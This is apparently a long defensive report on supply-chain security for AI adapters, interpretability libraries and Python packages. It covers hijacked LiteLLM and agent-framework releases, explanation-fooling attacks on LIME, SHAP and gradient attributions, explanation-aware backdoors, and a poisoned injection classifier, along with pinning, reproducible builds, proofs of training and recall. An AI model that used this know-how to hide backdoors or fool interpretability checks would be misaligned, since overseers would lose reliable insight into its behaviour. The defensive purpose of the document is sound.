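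The search uses the weights of both the model and the autoencoder. If these are on a hub, anyone can download them, so sharing an interpretability tool also helps people who want to evade it.

### Attribution methods

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For a loan application, it might give income a large positive score and postcode a small negative one. Most of these methods are ordinary code with no trained weights, so the main risk is that someone alters the model to make an untampered method give a false explanation.

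Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, make many variations of an input and observe how the model's output changes. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a model to exploit this. The variations are often unlike real data, such as an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of work experience, and a model can learn to recognise them:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. The model discriminates against real people, but LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from the harmless rule. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *SHLIME* on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, and got nearly identical results.

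Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone could retrain an image model to give misleading explanations while remaining accurate. In 2023 Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, combined this with a trigger. They trained image models to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × difference from the desired explanation

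When the trigger was present, the model gave the attacker's answer, and the explanation either highlighted an irrelevant part of the image or looked the same as it would have without the trigger. The attack evaded two defences that use explanations to locate triggers. In another test, the trigger made a malware detector classify malicious Android apps as safe, and the explanation highlighted the apps' harmless features.

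These experiments used tables, images and apps, not language model adapters. But the training formula would be easy to apply to an adapter, so Bruno shouldn't take an innocent-looking attribution as evidence that a stranger's adapter is clean.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination resisted models that were only moderately good at recognising artificial inputs, and its accuracy declined more gradually than LIME's as the models got better at recognising them. But they tested it only against attacks built for LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need an attack built for the combination.

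*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE, a method that uses no artificial inputs. AXE takes the features listed as important in an explanation, finds real cases with similar values of those features, and tests whether the model's outputs on these cases predict its output on the case in question. If a model's decisions depend on race but the explanation lists an irrelevant feature instead, the predictions will be poor. AXE detected the deception every time in the paper's replication of the LIME and SHAP attack.

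This is a better defence because it removes what the attack exploited. But it covers models that make decisions from tables of data, and it probably wouldn't catch a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the real cases. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes ways of manipulating SHAP that leave fewer signs than earlier attacks, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection methods can't completely eliminate misleading explanations of this kind.

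### Matching the check to the part

| What the user relies on | Suitable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder weights and configuration | A signature or hash from the original publisher | A fault the publisher put there |
| Labels | New labels, from passages the user collected | Features with no clear pattern |
| An autoencoder used for steering | The model's answers with and without it | Behaviour behind an unknown trigger |
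| A conclusion about what a model represents | A second, independently trained autoencoder | Text worded to fool both |
| An attribution | A test on real inputs, such as AXE | Triggers absent from those inputs |

Bruno should check the signature first because this takes little effort, and because new labels are of little use if someone can replace the weights afterwards. He should then regenerate the labels he needs, even if the publisher signed the old ones, since an honest publisher's labels may still be wrong.

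Two autoencoders are hard to compare feature by feature. They number their features differently, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can work similarly without having learned the same features. One may have a single feature for mathematics where another has several. Bruno should therefore compare the conclusions he can draw from each autoencoder, such as whether it has any feature that distinguishes deceptive passages from honest ones. If the downloaded autoencoder has no such feature and the other does, he has reason to investigate, though the difference could have a cause other than tampering.

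Agreement is also weaker evidence when someone may have chosen the text to mislead. Li and colleagues found that changes to the text designed for one model's autoencoder still worked on another's, though less well.

### Whether anyone has found a tampered tool

There appears to be no documented case of anyone distributing a tampered sparse autoencoder, probe, activation oracle or set of labels. The attack by Ahlers and colleagues is a laboratory demonstration, and the swapped labels above are a hypothetical example.

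Such attacks are probably rare, since few people use these tools and most who do are researchers with nothing an ordinary criminal could easily sell. A thief would do better to attack the libraries that load the tools, because those run code. The incentive to tamper with the tools themselves would grow if companies began using autoencoders or probes to decide whether a model is safe to release, since a false reading could then let an unsafe model through. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a user who found a swapped label would most likely take it for one of the many honest mistakes.

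## Pinning, inventories, rebuilding and recall

The libraries that load interpretability tools, such as SAELens and TransformerLens, are ordinary Python packages, so the usual defences against hijacked packages apply to them in full. Two hijacks in autumn 2026 show how well those defences work. For adapters, the same defences range from nearly as effective to almost useless.

### Two hijacked packages

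LiteLLM is a package that lets a program call more than 100 language-model services in the same way. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Once installed, it ran a credential stealer every time Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the version after an hour and 45 minutes. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the incident, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the version had about 49,000 downloads by then. Many of those were probably automatic.

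*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two of the company's staff, traces the attack to a mistake made nearly five months earlier. On 27 May someone put a file containing a master key into a public repository. The company soon noticed and overwrote the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for coding agents, where they found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. They used this token to steal two engineers' tokens.

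The attacker first tried to get a change to the release process approved normally. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The release process then fetched its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the records of these runs disappeared within 15 minutes of publication.

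LiteLLM normally also required approval for releases from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but it had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to speed them up. That probably made little difference, since the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The other hijack targeted `agent-framework`, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. On 17 November someone published two malicious versions 33 minutes apart, which also stole credentials whenever Python started. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says they were available for about 45 minutes and that the package has about 190,000 downloads a month, which works out at roughly 200 in that time. The attacker also sent the stolen data to a free web service that captured at most 50 requests, according to Read's analysis for Wiz, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*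 (2026). Five days later Microsoft still had not said how the hijack happened, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

Both stealers collected Hugging Face tokens. If Ana had installed either package, the attacker could have replaced her adapter too.

### Whether the signatures were valid

A developer can upload to PyPI with a long-lived token, which works like a password, or use Trusted Publishing, where PyPI gives short-lived permission to one particular release workflow. With Trusted Publishing, the developer doesn't have to store a long-lived token that could be lost. A package published this way can also carry an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow published it.

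In March 2026, an attacker hijacked LiteLLM and uploaded two malicious versions. PyPI (2026) traced the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner, and says that LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook argues that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the attack. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, Mozilla.ai claims that its own trusted publishing setup stops anyone from using a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package.

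The October hijack shows that this isn't always true. The attacker used stolen developer tokens to make the trusted workflow publish malware. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the version's signature and origin therefore looked correct.

LiteLLM's announcements about signing mostly concern its container images, so it isn't clear whether its PyPI files also had attestations. If they did, the attestations would have been valid, because an attestation identifies the workflow that published a file, and LiteLLM's real workflow published these files. An attestation doesn't have to list everything the workflow downloaded, including code from a lookalike repository. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored image-signing key with Sigstore's short-lived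 keys, which is an improvement but wouldn't have stopped the October attack.

The attacker seems to have uploaded the malicious Microsoft versions directly, bypassing the normal release process. Read found no matching release in the project's repository and no malicious code in its main branch, and the first malicious version lacked the source archive that legitimate releases include. If the upload was direct, the files probably had no valid attestation, because PyPI accepts attestations only through Trusted Publishing, but Read's analysis doesn't address this. A missing attestation would have protected users only if Microsoft's earlier releases had attestations and the users' installers required them.

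### Pinning an adapter and its parts

Users who had pinned an earlier version of either package were safe. Cornelißen recommends a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a project uses. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook warns that checking hashes would not by itself have stopped the March attack, because the malicious files were real uploads with valid hashes. A hash recorded before the attack would have kept a user on the old version, but one copied from PyPI during the attack would have matched the malicious file.

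Pinning works the same way for adapters. Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository a 40-character commit ID, which depends on the contents of every file. To use Ana's adapter, Bruno needs to fix three things:

```python
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct", revision=BASE_COMMIT)
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base, "ana/tenancy-lora", revision=ADAPTER_COMMIT)
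tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    "ana/tenancy-lora", revision=ADAPTER_COMMIT)
```

The names in capitals stand for commit IDs. The first command loads the base model explicitly, so PEFT doesn't load whichever one is listed in the adapter's configuration. The last command loads the chat template along with the tokenizer. If Bruno prefers the base model's versions of these, he can load them from that repository with `BASE_COMMIT`. If a model uses custom code from another repository, that code needs its own pin, set with `code_revision`.

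A publisher can move a branch name such as `main` or a label such as `v1.0` to a different commit, so neither is a pin. For two and a half hours, LiteLLM's container image labels `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to malicious images, but users who had pinned an image by its hash were unaffected.

A user who pins a commit still relies on the hub to send the right files for it. Python's package installer, pip, can check every package against a stored hash, but software that downloads models doesn't necessarily do this. The user can record each file's SHA-256 hash and check later downloads against it. They should also keep their own copy of the files, since the publisher could delete the repository.

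An interpretability tool needs more pins, because a reading depends on the library, the tool's weights, the labels and the base model. SAELens looks up autoencoders by short name in a list that comes with the package, so pinning the package fixes which repository each name refers to, but not necessarily which commit. Labels on a website such as Neuronpedia have no commit ID, so Bruno should save copies of the ones he uses.

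Pinning protects him if someone steals Ana's token and replaces her adapter, or if a publisher adds a malicious template days after uploading a model, as `Mir2k` did. It doesn't protect him from an adapter that was backdoored from the start, and it can keep him on a faulty version after Ana has fixed it. But it makes testing more worthwhile, because what he learns about a pinned combination stays true until he changes a pin.

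### Waiting before an update

Bruno has to update eventually, and the safest time is after others have had a chance to find problems. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October, and the Microsoft ones for less than an hour. Waiting one day would have avoided all of them. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests seven days for companies that run their own copy of PyPI. It also describes settings that make pip and uv, another installer, ignore anything uploaded after a chosen date.

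Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits to install new packages, because security companies examine them without needing victims first. A researcher at one such company, Upwind, reported the October version of LiteLLM 27 minutes after it appeared, nearly an hour before the LiteLLM team noticed.

Waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM was due to disclose a separate vulnerability on 27 October, according to Park. If the public fix came out that day, a user with a strict seven-day rule would have run a version with a publicly known flaw until 3 November. Exceptions for urgent fixes make sense, but Bruno should confirm each fix through a source other than the release notes, because an attacker can describe anything as an urgent fix.

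The same policy has a more mixed record on model hubs. Hugging Face disabled `Mir2k`'s models within three days of the malicious template, so waiting a week after the latest change would have worked. Waiting a week after the first upload might not have, because one of the models was four days old when its template changed. Git lets people choose the date on a commit, so Bruno should count from the day he first saw the change. But the fake Qwen2 campaign went on for at least four weeks, longer than the wait.

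Waiting before adopting a new adapter release does very little to protect against a backdoor in the weights, because hardly anyone is looking for one. Waiting works for software packages because other people are checking them in the meantime.

### What a bill of materials records

When news of the LiteLLM hijack broke, companies that used Python had to find out whether they had installed version 1.107.0. Those with a bill of materials for each system could search for the package name and version. The two main formats for bills of materials can now also describe models. CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, added support for models in 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles (sets of fields) for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024.

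| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, hashes and licence | Much the same |
| Training | Type of model, task, datasets | Type of model, hyperparameters, description of the training |
| Origin | A "pedigree" that lists the component's ancestors | Links such as "descendant of" and "trained on" |
| Performance and risks | Test results, limitations, ethical considerations | Test results, limitations, a safety risk assessment |

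Either format could describe Ana's adapter fairly well. An SPDX file could list the rank and α as hyperparameters and the base model as a dependency. CoSAI suggests computing one hash for a model's whole folder, which would let a bill of materials and a provenance record refer to exactly the same files.

But most of these fields come from the publisher, so a bill of materials for an adapter is only as accurate as its model card. If Ana names the wrong base model on the card, the bill will probably list the wrong one too.

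Merging causes a bigger problem because it produces a new file that matches none of the original hashes. Suppose Bruno merges Ana's adapter and a stranger's style adapter into the base model. He could list all three as ancestors and record the merge strengths in a general-purpose field, but if he uploads the merged file without doing so, that information is lost. CoSAI says auditors could use signed claims, "as available", to trace a biased model's ancestry, but one unrecorded merge is enough to prevent that.

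Software loses less in the same situation. A program that includes a copied library usually still contains recognisable pieces of it, such as function names and error messages, so a scanner can often rebuild a missing inventory. In a merged model, subtracting the base weights gives

W′ − W = c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

and infinitely many pairs of adapters have the same sum, just as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5. Nobody can list the ingredients from the merged file alone. It is possible, however, to test for one particular adapter, which is useful in a recall.

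### Comparing a package with its source

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then build a package themselves and compare its hash with the published file's. If the hashes match, the published file contains nothing that isn't in the source. This check would have caught the October LiteLLM release even though its signature was valid.

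In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) similarly compared every file in the release's source archive with the public repository. All but five matched a commit from that morning. Four of the five had an extra line that also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth had the line `data = "cook"`, which made the build program include the `cook` folder. That folder contained the malware, and no public commit had either the line or the folder.

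A quicker check is whether a new version on PyPI has a matching release on GitHub. The programmer Willison (2026) called a missing release a useful warning sign after seeing this in two March hijacks, including LiteLLM's. The check would also have worked for Microsoft's package. In October, though, LiteLLM's repository had a tag for version 1.107.0 and the tagged code was clean, so only comparing the files on PyPI with the tagged code could reveal the difference.

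A hijacked interpretability library could falsify researchers' results as well as steal their passwords, for example by setting one feature to zero before reporting the rest. The change would take only a line or two of Python, and anyone who compared the package with its source would see it.

### Retraining an adapter

An adapter's nearest equivalent to source code is everything that went into training it: the base model, data, training script, settings and random seed. The survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues found that most publishers leave out at least some of the data.

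Even with all of this, retraining rarely produces the same bytes, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000, because 1000.4 rounds to 1000 each time

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001, because 1000.8 rounds to 1001

A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and sometimes the timing. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so tiny differences in the sums can grow. PyTorch has settings that make a run repeatable on the same machine with the same software, but its developers don't promise identical results on different machines or versions.

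An exact match would also prove less than it does for software. It would show that the adapter came from that data, but somebody would still have to check the data. This is feasible for a small adapter. Lelle's poisoned training set had 571 messages, which a person could read in about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Twenty-five prompt injections that begin with the same odd phrase and are labeled BENIGN would be hard to miss. Publishing the data would therefore bring a small adapter much closer to readable software, even if nobody could reproduce the file exactly.

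If Bruno has the data and the script, a simpler option is to read the data and train his own adapter instead of using Ana's file. Training a small adapter takes little compute. He can't do this if Ana's data is private, which it often has to be, because real tenancy agreements contain people's names and addresses.

### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have tried to develop ways for a publisher to prove that a model came from a particular training run. These methods differ mainly in who does the extra computing.

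In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves checkpoints of the model at regular intervals and records which data was used between them. A verifier reruns some of these training segments and checks that each ends close to the saved result. Checkpoints of an adapter take fairly little storage. For an adapter with 18 million parameters, each checkpoint takes about 216 MB, including the two extra values that the usual optimizer keeps for each parameter, so 20 checkpoints would take 4.3 GB.

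The method has to tolerate small differences between machines, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) exploited this tolerance to forge proofs with less computation than honest training requires. Checking only some segments is also a poor way to find a backdoor. An attacker could confine the poisoned examples to one segment out of 20, and a verifier who reran five at random would miss that segment 75% of the time.

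Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the need for tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs, then rounds. Two machines will usually round to the same number, but they can differ when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two options. The trainer logs which way it rounded those values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three kinds of Nvidia GPU produced identical versions of GPT-2 and the image model ResNet-50. The auditor needs access to the training data and has to repeat the entire training run, which would be a serious expense for a large model but a minor one for most adapters.

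A zero-knowledge proof avoids that by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs that take 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training was. Creating them is still too slow to be practical for adapters. It took 15 minutes for each training step on an image model with 10 million weights and 16 examples per step. Lelle's runs used 3,200 examples each, which would take 200 such steps, or 50 hours. Lelle's base model also had 150 times as many weights as the image model, and the proof would have to cover calculations through all of them.

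Even a perfect proof of this kind would confirm only that Ana's adapter came from a dataset with a certain hash. It would be most useful when an independent reviewer has read the data and signed its hash, and Bruno wants to check that Ana used that dataset.

A training service that signs its own records would take far fewer resources than any of these methods. However, LiteLLM's release system was working as designed when it built the attacker's code. To guard against a similar failure, the training service would have to record the hash of every input, and somebody would have to compare those hashes with the expected ones.

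### Recalling a package

Recalls of Python packages work fairly well. PyPI can quarantine a version, which stops new installations within minutes, and then publish a numbered advisory. The advisory for the March versions of LiteLLM, PYSEC-2026-2, identifies the package by name and version, so programs can automatically compare it with a company's lockfiles and inventories.

Stopping new downloads is not enough, though. LiteLLM's container images stayed up for almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package, because the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry. Users who had installed the package needed to change every password and token on the machine. Cornelißen relays a warning against starting the removal with pip, because pip is itself a Python program and would have run the stealer again.

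A signature also remains valid after a recall. Anyone who kept a malicious LiteLLM image can still verify it with the key the company used in October, so users have to either reject the image by its hash or stop trusting the old key, which also means rejecting every earlier image signed with it.

### Recalling an adapter

Hugging Face can disable a repository as quickly as PyPI can quarantine a package, but this doesn't affect copies on other sites, so a copy of a `timdedid` model stayed on Ollama after the originals were gone. The copy should have been easy to catch, because it had the same hash and account name. According to ThreatRoundup, Malspark had identified it by 27 November, two days before KIberblick found it still available.

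There appears to be no widely used advisory system for adapters that would have alerted Ollama automatically. Creating one wouldn't be difficult, and it could use commit IDs and file hashes in place of version numbers. It would work for exact copies. Changed copies need other methods:

| What someone did with the adapter | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Copied the files | Compare the hashes |
| Rescaled A and B, or changed the file format | Compare the products BA |
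| Merged it into the base model | Subtract the base weights and look for the adapter's output directions |
| Merged it, then quantised the result | The same test, but rounding errors may hide the answer |
| Trained a new adapter on its answers | Test the behaviour |

Bruno can test whether a recalled adapter was part of a merge without knowing the merge strengths or anything about the other adapter. Suppose someone merged two rank-16 adapters into a matrix with 4,096 rows. The difference W′ − W can change the output only in combinations of 32 directions, 16 from each adapter. If the recalled adapter was one of the two, every column of its matrix B normally lies in the space these directions span. A random column would have, on average, only 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of its squared length in that space. The figure for an adapter that wasn't merged would be higher than this, because real adapters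 for the same base model probably share some directions, but it should still be well below 100%.

This should survive the rounding in an ordinary 16-bit file, since the rounding errors are small and scattered over all 4,096 directions. With 4 bits per weight, those errors may be as large as the adapter's correction. Nobody seems to have tried this test on a large collection of merged models, so its real error rates are unknown.

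The test also requires the recalled adapter, so if a hub deletes a malicious adapter completely, other people can no longer check merged models for it. The hub should instead block downloads and keep the file for investigators, or at least publish the output directions from each matrix B. Publishing only the directions would let people search for the adapter without giving them a working copy.

Hugging Face already lists many models under the ones they came from, so it could also notify the owners of every model listed under a recalled adapter. The listings depend on publishers naming the source model in their model cards, so the notices would miss publishers who left that field blank and anyone who had merged the adapter for private use.

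Users of a recalled adapter may have to undo some of its effects as well as remove it. Victims of a credential stealer can change their passwords. If Bruno learns that his injection classifier had a backdoor, he has to find out which messages it wrongly let through. If he kept the messages, he can run them through a clean classifier and look at those where the two disagree. If he didn't, removing the adapter will protect him only from future attacks.
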